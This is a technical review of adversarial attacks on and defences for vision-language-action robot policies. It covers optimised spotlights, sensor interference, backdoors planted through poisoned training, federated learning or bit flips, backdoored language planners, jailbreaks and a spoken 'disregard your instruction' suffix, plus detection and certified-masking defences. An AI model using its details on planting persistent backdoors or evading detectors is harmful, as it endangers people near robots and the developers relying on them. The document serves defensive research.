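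The attacks mainly target SmolVLA, a small VLA model. Watanabe and colleagues froze its visual encoder and trained from scratch the part that produces actions. They trained one version on ordinary images and another on images whose hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness they had randomly changed, keeping the demonstrated actions the same. This common technique is called colour augmentation. The table gives success rates in percent, from 500 attempts per suite.

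| Model | Light | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Normal | 81.2 | 89.4 | 58.4 |
| Undefended | Random spotlights | 15.4 | 7.8 | 22.4 |
| Undefended | Optimised spotlight | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour augmentation | Normal | 79.4 | 89.8 | 50.2 |
| Colour augmentation | Random spotlights | 77.4 | 91.6 | 49.2 |
| Colour augmentation | Optimised spotlight | 78.8 | 93.2 | 47.2 |

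On these figures, colour augmentation solves the problem, though it lowers the score on Long by about eight points and the other scores very slightly. The augmented model did no worse on Object under the optimised light than under random lights, which may mean that FLARE had optimised the light specifically against the undefended model. Watanabe and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the search against the augmented model.

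Random spotlights alone cause most of the undefended SmolVLA's losses, so its main weakness is poor tolerance of unfamiliar light. The attacker's search accounts for the remaining losses. Watanabe and colleagues make a similar argument, citing LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark on which small changes in task and position reduce leading models' success rates to nearly zero. OpenVLA is vulnerable too, as an optimised spotlight cut its success on Spatial from 84.0% to 1.6%. Some failures would be dangerous on a real robot, since SmolVLA's arm strayed up to 115.5 centimetres from its normal path.

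### The grayscale test

To find out what the augmented model had learned, Watanabe and colleagues removed the colour from the camera images and ran the LIBERO tasks again. The undefended model's success rate fell to 0% on Spatial, 10% on Object and 0% on Long. The augmented model succeeded in 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8% of attempts, almost exactly its results with colour, so it had learned to do the tasks without using colour.

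This is because the augmentation rotated the hue of the training images (each colour's position on the colour circle) by up to 180 degrees in either direction, which covers the whole circle. A red bowl might look green at one training step and purple at the next, while the correct action stayed the same. Hue therefore didn't help predict the correct action, and the policy did best by relying on shape and position. Ignoring hue doesn't lower scores on LIBERO, because its tasks rarely include two objects that differ only in colour.

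Watanabe and colleagues describe the result as a visual encoder that has degraded into a grayscale processor. That can't be literally right for SmolVLA, because they froze its encoder. The encoder's features presumably still carry colour, and the layers that use them have learned to ignore it.

High success in the grayscale test shows that a policy can manage these tasks without colour, but the same policy might still use colour where a task requires it. Watanabe and colleagues therefore had a small real arm, the SO-101, pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as the instruction directed. Under normal light, the undefended SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the augmented one in 48.8%. Converted back into counts, the augmented robot took the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, about what random choice would produce, and failed in some other way four times.

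Removing information from the input can expose other shortcuts. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on a real UR5 arm, tested a fine-tuned OpenVLA model on black images after its training accuracy had quickly reached 100%. The test suggested that the model's predictions depended very little on anything relevant in the scene.

### Holding hue fixed

ChromaGuard, the remedy that Watanabe and colleagues propose, is a small change to the augmentation. They state its goal as another min-max problem:

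$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi_{\text{CG}}}\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(T(x;\phi)),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \phi=(h,s,v,c,\gamma),\quad h=0$$

$T$ alters the hue $h$, saturation $s$, brightness $v$, contrast $c$ and sharpness $\gamma$ of the image $x$, and $y$ is the demonstrated action. This augmentation differs from the earlier one only in fixing $h$ at zero. Brightness still varies from 0.2 to 3 times its normal value, and saturation from 0 to 4 times. A red ball in the new training set may look dark, washed out or glaring, but any colour it keeps is red, so hue still predicts which ball to take.

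The formula uses the worst $\phi$ for every image. Finding it would take too much computing for a VLA model, so Watanabe and colleagues draw $\phi$ at random. They therefore minimise the average loss over all permitted changes, which can be low even if a rare combination still makes the robot fail. This matters less here than it would for a patch, which has thousands of pixel values to optimise. ChromaGuard varies only four quantities, so random draws over 100,000 training steps will come close to most combinations. Still, the method is data augmentation with a well-chosen restriction, and calling it "adversarial training" overstates what it does.

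These are the success rates on the real arm, in percent:

| Task | Light | Undefended | Colour augmentation | ChromaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red ball | Normal | 67.5 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| One red ball | Spotlight | 0.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Red or blue ball | Normal | 78.8 | 48.8 | 95.0 |
| Red or blue ball | Spotlight | 21.3 | 37.5 | 88.8 |

ChromaGuard protects as well as full augmentation when colour is irrelevant, and far better when colour matters. On the two-ball task, the robot using ChromaGuard never took the wrong ball in 80 trials under normal light, and did so twice under the spotlight. ChromaGuard's advantage over full augmentation on this task is much too large to be due to chance.

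It is a little surprising that this works so well, because a coloured lamp shifts the apparent hue of whatever it lights and ChromaGuard never trains on shifted hues. A spotlight also has an edge and casts shadows, whereas the augmentation changes the whole image evenly. The cameras' automatic exposure and white balance stayed on and may have undone part of the change. The security survey by Liu and colleagues lists automatic exposure among the conditions that a physical attack has to work under. Watanabe and colleagues tried several lights on the real arm and kept the most effective, but they did not explore attacks that adapt to the defence.

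None of the ChromaGuard variants with fixed hue took the wrong ball under normal light, so keeping hue fixed is apparently enough to preserve colour. The protection comes from varying the other properties widely. Success under the spotlight fell to 45.0% with narrower ranges for brightness and saturation, and to 60.0% with brightness fixed as well as hue. Fixing saturation made no measurable difference. A harder task used red and pink balls, which have similar hues and differ mostly in properties that ChromaGuard does vary. Its success rate on this task was 82.5% under normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, where all its failures came from taking the wrong ball.

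The results do not hold for every model. With ChromaGuard, the larger policy π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of trials on the two-ball task and chose the wrong ball in all the others. But without the defence, π0.5 already chose almost at random, with 47.5% success, so it had little colour discrimination to preserve. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the cause.

Ordinary augmentation may also be less harmful than these experiments imply. By default, the software they used, LeRobot, shifts hue by at most 18 degrees in either direction, and they widened this range tenfold. An 18-degree shift would make a red ball look slightly orange or pink, but never blue. They tested narrower ranges only with hue already fixed, so it remains unclear how much colour discrimination a robot loses at the default setting.

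### Where the idea comes from

Training a policy to act the same way despite errors in what it observes is older than VLA models. It comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defined the problem for an agent in state $s$ whose adversary can show it any false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action by looking at $\nu(s)$, but the world moves on from the true state $s$. Since the true state hasn't changed, the right action hasn't either. Training can therefore penalise the policy for changing its action anywhere within the set:

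$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D$ measures the difference between two distributions over actions, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty makes the policy steadier but does not solve the underlying problem. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), notes that the earlier work gave no explicit algorithm for finding the best policy, and that a best policy that follows the same rule at every step may not exist. It instead alternates between training the agent and training an adversary to deceive it.

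This framework also explains how colour augmentation went wrong. Suppose two states require different actions, but their sets $B(s)$ overlap. For an observation in the overlap, the penalty pushes the policy towards both actions, and the easiest way to reduce it is to act identically in both states. Rotating hue through the full circle nearly creates such an overlap. A ball that looks blue in a training image may really be the red one, and the robot could identify it only by comparing it with the other colours in the image. ChromaGuard shrinks $B(s)$ until the sets for "red on the left" and "red on the right" are separate again. Designers of training disturbances have to know which features the tasks depend on, and a benchmark won't reveal a mistake about a feature it never tests.

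### Disturbing images, instructions and actions together

A VLA model learns from recorded demonstrations, so an adversary used in training gets no feedback from a running environment on the effects of its deception. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the older idea to this setting. It covers more kinds of disturbance than ChromaGuard and keeps part of the worst-case search.

They built it mainly on π0, which produces an action chunk by starting from random noise and shifting it step by step towards a plausible action. In training, a demonstrated chunk $A$ and random noise $\epsilon$ give the mixture $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ must then predict the direction $u$ of the straight line between the two. For an observation $o$, which includes the images and the instruction, the loss is

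$$\ell(o,A)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o)-u\big\rVert^2$$

RobustVLA adds two terms to it:

$$\min_\theta\ \ \ell(o,A)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{in}}\max_{\eta}\ \ell\big(\omega_*(o)+\eta,\,A\big)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{out}}\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(o,\,A+\delta\big)$$

The second term disturbs the input but keeps the demonstrated action $A$ as the target. The function $\omega_*$ applies one type of disturbance, such as blur, image rotation or a reworded instruction, and $\eta$ is faint image noise of at most 8/255 per pixel, chosen to raise the loss. The third term leaves the input unchanged and shifts the target by the most damaging small error $\delta$, about 1.5% of an action's range. Guo and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, which discourages a model from being too certain of one exact answer. Both terms have a weight of 1.

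A scoring rule selects the disturbance at each step:

$$\omega_*=\arg\max_{\omega}\left[\,r_n(\omega)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{N_\omega}}\,\right]$$

Here $r_n(\omega)$ is the amount by which disturbance $\omega$ raises the loss above its value on the clean input, $n$ is the number of steps so far, and $N_\omega$ is the number of times the rule has chosen $\omega$. The first part favours the disturbances that currently do the most harm. The second part, weighted by $\alpha$, makes sure the rule tries rarely chosen ones again.

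Guo and colleagues tested the result on LIBERO with 17 disturbances in four groups. These are average success rates in percent, with the group averages computed from their figures:

| Disturbance | π0 | Random disturbances | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Actions (5 types) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| Images (6 types) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3 types) | 74.8 | 67.2 | 76.9 |
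| Instructions (3 types) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

Training on randomly selected input disturbances (middle column) helped with images but made the policy worse at coping with odd instructions and changed surroundings, and overall the policy did slightly worse than with no extra training. RobustVLA with its two extra terms but without the scoring rule averaged 69.3%, so the rule adds about seven points. Random sampling worked well for ChromaGuard, where it covered four adjustable properties of one image, but it seems to work much less well when the disturbances are of quite different kinds.

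About half of the 14-point average gain comes from two of the 17 disturbances, dead pixels (20.8% to 93.8%) and Gaussian noise on the image (51.4% to 93.8%). Performance under adversarial instructions improved by one point. The policy still does worst when its actions are disturbed, probably because a wrong movement takes the arm away from what the demonstrations cover, and RobustVLA adds no new demonstrations. Guo and colleagues cite external force as evidence that the training carries over to disturbances it never included, but performance there rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

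They also conclude that training against one kind of disturbance helps with others, but their ablations support this in only one direction. Training with the input term alone raised average success under disturbed actions by four points, while training with the action term alone slightly lowered average success under disturbed images, because losses on rotated and shifted images outweighed large gains on dead pixels.

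Lighting is one of the 17 disturbances, and even the undefended π0 still succeeds 94.3% of the time under it. This test is much milder than FLARE's spotlights. RobustVLA also trains on altered colours, so a grayscale test would help show what the policy has learned to ignore.

On a real FR5 arm with 25 demonstrations per task, RobustVLA beat π0 by 65.6 points across four groups of disturbances. More demonstrations narrow the gap. On the task where Guo and colleagues varied the number, going from 25 to 100 demonstrations raised π0 from 37.5% to 65.0%, but RobustVLA only from 92.5% to 95.0%. Some of RobustVLA's advantage with 25 demonstrations therefore comes from coping better with scarce data, but a 30-point lead remains with 100.

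### Disturbances the training left out

Mixing clean and disturbed examples may not be the best way to train. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) train in two stages, with the same loss throughout. The first stage uses disturbed instructions and then disturbed images, both gradually more severe, and the second returns to clean data. They argue that the two kinds of data pull the weights in conflicting directions, since clean images reward attention to fine detail and disturbed ones reward ignoring it. But their measurements on OpenVLA show weak agreement more than conflict. The cosine similarity between the clean and disturbed gradients was 0.09 for text and 0.51 for images, and it would be negative if the gradients conflicted.

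They tested disturbances that the training had included ("seen") and others that it had not. Success rates on OpenVLA, in percent:

| Training | Text, seen | Text, unseen | Images, seen | Images, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Clean and disturbed mixed | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Two stages | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

Training in two stages beats mixing by at most three points. The last column matters most for robots that face unfamiliar visual conditions, and it shows no improvement. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which they found on all three models they tried. Their method helps much more with disturbed instructions. When an attacker inserted text into its instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in under 2% of attempts before this training and in 72% to 86% after it, depending on the type of insertion.

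Xie and colleagues also compare their method with RobustVLA, and theirs does better under most of the five disturbances. Their 15 π0 figures for the undefended model and earlier defences match those of Guo and colleagues to the tenth of a point, so they probably come from the earlier paper and not from a new run on identical tasks. Results also depend more on a disturbance's strength than on its name. In this comparison, OpenVLA with two-stage training succeeds in 1.0% of attempts under "Gaussian noise", against 60.9% for RobustVLA. In Xie and colleagues' main results, an OpenVLA model also trained in two stages succeeds in 65.0% of attempts under a disturbance with the same label.

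*PerturBot* (2026) also suggests that the protection is narrow. It fine-tunes π0.5 with three types of disturbance and scores the policy's grounding in three respects. Each type raised one score by about 0.23 or more and left the other two almost unchanged. Training on a single type raised task success from 42% to between 52% and 56%, and training on two of the tested pairs raised it to 64% and 66%, though with margins of error of 13 or 14 points.

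If no training set can include every disturbance, another option is to change the network and add none. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, traced much of the damage from blurred or noisy images to the projector between the encoder and the language model. They added a parallel path that computes how the feature channels vary together across the image and turns down those that vary on their own, on the theory that noise does not line up with meaningful content. The ordinary projector stays in place to preserve the fine detail that precise movements need:

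$$Z=\text{MLP}(X)+\tanh(\lambda)\cdot\text{IB}(X)$$

$X$ contains the encoder's features, $\text{MLP}$ is the ordinary projector, $\text{IB}$ is the filtering path and $\lambda$ controls its strength. The policy never saw a corrupted image in training, yet its average success over the four LIBERO suites under the most severe image corruptions rose from 40.3% to 67.4%, and success on clean images did not fall. But the theory suits accidental noise better than attacks, since an attacker can design a pattern that shifts many channels together.

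*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) groups these three methods as empirical defences, meaning that they have been shown to resist the disturbances tested, but not every attack of the same kind. For example, none of the 17 disturbances in *RobustVLA* is an optimised patch.

### Interference with the sensors

Some attackers interfere with the camera instead of changing the scene. Lasers can overexpose an image or add coloured stripes, electromagnetic interference can splice parts of different frames together, and ultrasound can make a camera's stabiliser blur a still picture. These attacks need special equipment within range of the robot but no knowledge of the model. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, using recordings of real interference and published descriptions of its effects.

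For the defence, they trained each model on clean data and then continued with 30% attacked data, choosing the camera attack and its strength at random. The table gives success rates in percent before and after this training, for medium-strength attacks. The averages over the four LIBERO suites are computed from their figures.

| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 → 73.7 | 97.1 → 96.4 |
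| Overexposure by laser | 52.5 → 70.4 | 94.9 → 97.0 |
| Projected image | 42.5 → 45.2 | 95.8 → 96.2 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 42.6 → 61.6 | 95.7 → 96.4 |
| Laser stripes | 24.4 → 68.2 | 90.3 → 95.8 |
| Spliced frames | 4.2 → 15.6 | 74.6 → 93.2 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.1 → 44.4 | 68.4 → 96.5 |

For OpenVLA, the gains from training range from 44 points against blur and laser stripes to under three against projected images. Blur and stripes distort a scene in a regular way that a model can learn to compensate for. A projected image adds false content, and a spliced frame puts part of the scene in the wrong place, so OpenVLA has less information from which to recover the real scene. OpenVLA-OFT performed well under most of the attacks even before this training. Lu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to its additional camera and its use of proprioception, which suggests that a second source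 of information helps more than the training against several of these attacks.

They tested the defended models on the same six types of attack used in training, so it is generous to describe the training, as they do, as a defence against out-of-distribution disturbances. They did not report results for the defended models at the strongest setting. They also offered no defence against the microphone attacks, although a spoken suffix telling the robot to disregard its instruction and stay still cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 7% on Spatial and zero on the other suites. The instruction training of Xie and colleagues addresses a very similar weakness.

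The real-robot results give more reason for caution. On a Franka arm, the undefended OpenVLA-OFT completed eight of ten attempts without interference and at most one of ten under each camera attack. It never succeeded under electromagnetic stripes, although in simulation it had succeeded in about 90% of attempts or more at every stripe strength. Lu, Chen and colleagues say the real-robot results agree closely with their simulations, but for this attack they do not. The simulated attacks are evidently milder than the real ones, at least for this model, and the defended models were never tested against the real ones.

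## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The training defences described so far assume that the defender controls training. Robot developers often don't, because they download a base model, pay another firm to fine-tune it, or pool updates from many customers. An attacker anywhere in that chain can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a mug on the table, a phrase in the instruction or a certain pose of the arm. It can be an ordinary object because the attacker has trained the network to respond to it, whereas an adversarial patch exploits a weakness the network already has.

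Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a poisoned model passes them. In *BadVLA* (2025), an early backdoor for VLA models, an attacker who controls the training makes the model's visual part produce abnormal features whenever the trigger is in view. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Poisoned OpenVLA models succeeded in 93% to 100% of attempts at tasks from the LIBERO benchmark without the trigger, and in 0% to 5% with it.

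### Navigation agents that learn together

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022) studied this setup in *Navigation as Attackers Wish?*, using agents that follow written directions through simulated homes, with each home as one participant. The server never sees a household's images, which protects privacy but also hides poisoned data.

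In one study, an attacker controls five of 61 homes and teaches the agent to walk towards any view that contains a certain noise pattern. The researchers tested two agents, EnvDrop and CLIP-ViL, on the R2R dataset of routes. In homes the agents had never seen, EnvDrop chose the marked view at 68% of the steps where the pattern appeared and CLIP-ViL at 85%, compared with 5% for both without the attack. Success at following ordinary directions stayed at 46.5% for EnvDrop and fell from 53.4% to 52.2% for CLIP-ViL.

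The server can't simply reject unusual updates, because an unusual update may come from an honest but unusual house. However, every honest home teaches the agent to match words to views, such as "walk along the corridor" to the view of the corridor. A poisoned home teaches it to ignore the words when the pattern appears. Prompt-Based Aggregation (PBA) tries to detect this difference. One training round goes as follows:

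1. The server picks 12 homes and sends each the current model and two short vectors of learnable numbers, $p_V$ and $p_L$, called prompts.
2. Each home adds the prompts to the inputs of the layer that matches words to views. If $h_t$ represents the view at step $t$ and $u_j$ the $j$-th word, the attention on that word becomes
$$\beta_{t,j}=\text{softmax}_j\big((u_j+p_L)^\top W\,(h_t+p_V)\big)$$
where $W$ is a learned matrix. The home then trains for five passes over its own data, which changes both the model and the prompts.
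3. The homes send back their changes. The server joins each home's two prompt changes into one vector $\Delta p_i$, keeps only the signs, and compares every pair of homes:
$$\text{Sim}(i,k)=\cos\big(\text{sign}(\Delta p_i),\ \text{sign}(\Delta p_k)\big)$$
4. The server repeatedly selects the home whose prompts changed most like those of the others. With one attacker expected among the 12, this rule keeps eight homes and sets four aside.
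5. The server averages the weight changes of the selected homes and resets the prompts for the next round.

The server therefore infers a broken match between words and images from how two small vectors moved, without measuring the match directly. Comparing the attention layer's weights instead worked less well, probably because a few passes of training barely change them.

The table shows how often the agents followed the trigger in unseen homes, in percent. RxR is a second, larger set of routes. Trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each weight, and Bulyan also selects updates that resemble one another. FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes from its own clean data.

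| Method | R2R, EnvDrop | R2R, CLIP-ViL | RxR, EnvDrop | RxR, CLIP-ViL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Plain averaging | 68 | 85 | 66 | 73 |
| Trimmed mean | 74 | 84 | 81 | 83 |
| Bulyan | 77 | 94 | 77 | 76 |
| FLTrust | 88 | 97 | 75 | 96 |
| PBA | 64 | 76 | 41 | 49 |

PBA has the lowest rate in every column and hardly affects ordinary navigation. But on R2R it improves on plain averaging by only four and nine points, and on RxR the agents still follow the trigger in more than 40% of steps. The three older methods did worse than plain averaging in 11 of 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues explain that when Bulyan wrongly discards honest homes, the attacker gets a larger share of the average.

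An adaptive attack in which the malicious homes returned their prompts unchanged raised the trigger's success by four to seven points on R2R. For EnvDrop in unseen homes, success reached 68%, the same rate as under plain averaging, so the defence no longer helped. A subtler attacker might do better still, since the server has no proof that a home's prompts and weights came from the same training. With ten or more malicious homes, the trigger worked almost every time under every defence tested.

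PBA is best read as an early result. The trigger was digital noise added to a whole view, and Zhang and colleagues concede that a real object would look different from each viewpoint. In most of the VLA studies below, the attacker is at the firm that trains or distributes the model. PBA wouldn't help there because the defender has no honest participants to compare the attacker with.

### Language planners and guard models

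Some robots use a language model to plan in words, and other software carries out the plan. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 planners for driving and household tasks. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned planner that performs well, so users adopt it. Trigger words in the request, or in a database that the planner consults, worked nearly every time. Triggers in the physical scene, such as a bin at the roadside, worked in 65% to 90% of cases and required no access to the running system. Once triggered, the poisoned planners accelerated towards obstacles or put a knife on a bed. Jiao and colleagues report that the attacks withstood the defences they tried.

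Planners also face jailbreaks, requests worded to get past a model's safety rules. Wang and colleagues cite work that jailbroke robots through spoken conversation. Safety training, which teaches the planner to refuse harmful requests, is a model-based defence because it changes the planner's weights. A guard model is a separate network that checks the request or the plan and leaves the planner unchanged. Later fine-tuning can weaken a planner's safety training, but it doesn't affect the guard. However, a guard that reads only the request can't detect a trigger in the scene. Results on backdoored VLA models suggest that guards give modest protection. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined a trigger phrase with a trigger object to make OpenVLA perform an action sequence of the attacker's choosing. The attack worked in 75% of attempts, and in 55% when a language model judged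 the instructions. Adding a protective sentence to each instruction stopped the attack completely, but the robot then failed every normal task too.

### Repairing the weights

The *AttackVLA* tests covered only defences that act while the robot runs. Other groups have tried to remove backdoors from the weights, most obviously by further training on clean data. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survives this, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Inject Once Survive Later* that it mostly doesn't. They poisoned base models, then fine-tuned them on clean LIBERO data as a customer would. With the trigger present, the OpenVLA model with the BadVLA backdoor recovered to an average success rate of 62%, compared with close to zero in the original study.

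Their own attack, INFUSE, survived the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 95% of attempts without the trigger and in 3% with it. Zhou and colleagues had found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the visual encoder, the projector and the language model 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle actions and joint positions. INFUSE puts the backdoor in the parts that barely change. Their attack success score is 100% when the trigger causes total failure and performance without it is intact. After clean fine-tuning, a backdoor in the stable parts scored 95.3%, one spread over the whole model scored 42.2%, and one in the parts that change most scored 10.8%.

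Location can't be the whole explanation, because BadVLA also plants its backdoor in the visual part. The attacks also differ in that INFUSE trains the model on specific wrong actions, while BadVLA only pushes the features away from normal, without specifying the resulting action. That may make BadVLA easier to undo, but Zhou and colleagues don't test this. A customer can't rely on clean fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, because it works only if the attacker didn't plan for it.

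A second repair compares the suspect model with a clean base model and resets the modules that differ most. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, resetting 20% of the modules lowered INFUSE's attack success only from 95.3% to 90.4%. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower average of 60.1% for the same attack and the same 20%, ranging from 21% on Spatial to 99% on Goal. The two groups define attack success differently, but both definitions give nearly the same values here, so the gap probably comes from how each group carried out the attack or the repair. The reset had no effect on BadVLA, whose attack success was still 99.9%. How much a module has changed is evidently a poor guide to whether the trigger acts through it. The method also needs a clean base model, which someone who downloaded a poisoned one doesn't have.

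Pruning removes suspicious units from the network. When Fu and colleagues pruned INFUSE models, the backdoor stayed but the models lost most of their ordinary skill. Without the trigger, the pruned model failed all 500 attempts on the Spatial suite. In incomplete runs on the other suites, success without the trigger was 43% on Object, 1% on Goal and zero on Long. Pruning depends on the assumption that some units serve the backdoor and aren't needed for normal control, but the units removed here apparently were needed.

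In trigger search, the defender tries to reconstruct the unknown trigger from the model, then trains the model not to respond to it. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, tested two such methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, on real robots running OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a model for grasping with a robotic hand. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. It caused the unsafe action in 90% to 97% of trials without a defence, and in 47% to 93% with trigger search. One likely reason the defence often failed is that these methods come from image classification, where the attacker's goal is one of a fixed list of labels. A robot can fail through countless different movements, so the search has no clear target. Li and colleagues instead argue that such methods miss triggers that combine image and text, but that doesn't explain this result, because the checkerboard is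 purely visual.

Defenders also can't rely on inspecting the training data. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker creates by flipping a few bits of the model's weights, without poisoned examples or retraining.

### Checking features while the robot runs

The best results so far come from methods that leave the weights poisoned and look for signs of the trigger in the model's features. Bera, the method proposed in *When Attention Betrays*, records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features from successful runs. It then flags any image region whose features $b_j$ lie too far from them:

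$$(b_j-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu)>\tau$$

If the region also draws unusual attention in the deeper layers, Bera masks it and a small network fills in the gap. Attack success fell to between 3% and 13%, and task success without a trigger dropped by at most one trial in 30. On DexGraspVLA, the robot completed the intended task in 74% of the trials with a trigger.

TrustVLA adds a test of whether the suspicious region is really responsible. It computes an anomaly score $R(X)$ for the image $X$, based mainly on how the model's uncertainty varies across regions and layers, and sets the threshold $\tau$ from clean runs. If the score exceeds $\tau$, the method covers small candidate regions $S$ in turn and accepts one only if covering it returns the score to normal:

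$$R(X)>\tau\quad\text{and}\quad R(M_S(X))\le\tau$$

Here $M_S(X)$ is the image with $S$ covered, and $S$ may include at most 16 of OpenVLA's 256 regions. TrustVLA then paints over the accepted region before the model chooses its action. With the trigger in view, average task success over the four LIBERO suites rose from zero to 90% against BadVLA and 94% against INFUSE. TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean attempts for each attack. Harmless white and grey squares also set off no alarms in 40 attempts, so the detector doesn't react to just any unfamiliar patch.

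On a real robot arm running π0.5, with a purple block as the trigger, TrustVLA raised the number of successes in 30 attempts from 1 to 15 for collecting toy strawberries and from 1 to 24 for stacking blocks. Even without the trigger, the poisoned model succeeded in only 17 strawberry attempts, compared with 26 for a clean model, so this backdoor would have been noticeable in an ordinary test.

Bera and TrustVLA share several authors, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Fu and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that trained the poisoned model to keep its features looking normal. TrustVLA still detected the trigger in all 100 attempts, but they tested the attack at only two strengths on one suite. Both methods also rely on the trigger being visual and compact. Bera did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fitted the scene, than when it was a checkerboard.

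Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built a backdoor that is triggered by a particular reading of the joint positions together with one word in the instruction, and needs no visual cue. A different word switches it off. On SmolVLA it produced the attacker's action for about two thirds of the recorded frames tested. A detector of outlying actions missed most of these, though it had caught an earlier backdoor based on joint positions almost every time. Two other detectors caught them, but only after the trigger had appeared. The threat is less practical than it appears from these figures, because the tests used single recorded frames and the attacker must feed the false joint reading to the policy at every step.

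### Cleaning the image or clearing the table

General image cleaning does little against these attacks. Heavy JPEG compression left INFUSE's attack success at 87.5% in tests by Zhou and colleagues, and BadVLA's at 100% in tests by Fu and colleagues. Compression can destroy the fine detail that some adversarial patterns depend on, but a trigger object such as a blue mug remains recognisable. Painting over the trigger works, but only for that image. The weights still hold the learned response, so the robot will misbehave again the next time the detector misses the trigger or is switched off.

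A physical check can be simpler when the trigger is an object that doesn't belong in the workspace. Before a run, an operator can remove everything that isn't on the task's list, without knowing which object is the trigger. This would have removed the purple block in the *TrustVLA* tests and the blue cube that Li and colleagues used on a real arm in *AttackVLA*. The check is feasible in a factory cell but much harder in a kitchen, where people often move mugs in and out. It also fails when the task needs the trigger object. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used cups, bottles and boxes both as triggers and as things for the robot to handle.

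## Masking the image to get a guarantee

TrustVLA covers suspicious regions of the image to check whether one contains a trigger. CertVLA, a defence from August 2026, also covers parts of the image, but without trying to locate the attack. It runs the policy many times on the same camera image, with different parts hidden each time, and compares the resulting actions. If they agree closely enough throughout a run, the run gets a certificate, which is a proof that the executed actions stayed within a stated distance of actions that no patch below a stated size could have influenced. The proof holds whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows about the defence. None of the defences described so far can offer such a guarantee.

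CertVLA acts on the image and doesn't need to change the policy's weights, so it is a physical defence in the sense used here. The exception is one of the four policies in its tests, which was fine-tuned on masked images.

### Why one mask must hide the patch

OpenVLA's images are 224 pixels wide, so the pixels in a row can be numbered from 0 to 223. In this example, the patch is at most 38 pixels wide, a size that CertVLA uses when studying its settings. Three masks, each 100 pixels wide, start at pixels 0, 63 and 126.

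- A patch that starts anywhere from 0 to 62 ends at pixel 99 or earlier, so the mask over pixels 0 to 99 hides all of it.
- A patch that starts from 63 to 125 ends by pixel 162, where the middle mask ends.
- A patch that starts at 126 or later lies under the last mask, which reaches the edge of the image.

A 39-pixel patch could start at pixel 62 and end at pixel 100, and then no mask would hide it completely. The same argument works from top to bottom, so nine square masks in a three-by-three grid are enough for any 38-pixel square. In general, masks of width $M$ placed $s$ pixels apart cover every patch of width $P$ as long as

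$$P \le M - s + 1$$

and the masks reach both edges. To cover the 50-pixel patches in the tests by Xu and colleagues, nine masks would each have to be 108 pixels wide.

The patch may move between policy queries, but it must never exceed the size limit in the image. A printed square that appears 38 pixels wide from across the table can appear much larger in the image from a nearby wrist camera. The guarantee also fails against two patches far apart, or a spotlight that changes the whole scene, because no single mask would hide the attack.

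### Why agreement is enough

One of the nine masks hides the patch, but which one is unknown. CertVLA solves this by masking the image twice. Let $A_i$ be the action chunk that the policy predicts with mask $i$ on the image, and $A_{i,j}$ the chunk it predicts with both masks $i$ and $j$. The $A_{i,j}$ form a nine-by-nine grid, with $i$ giving the row and $j$ the column.

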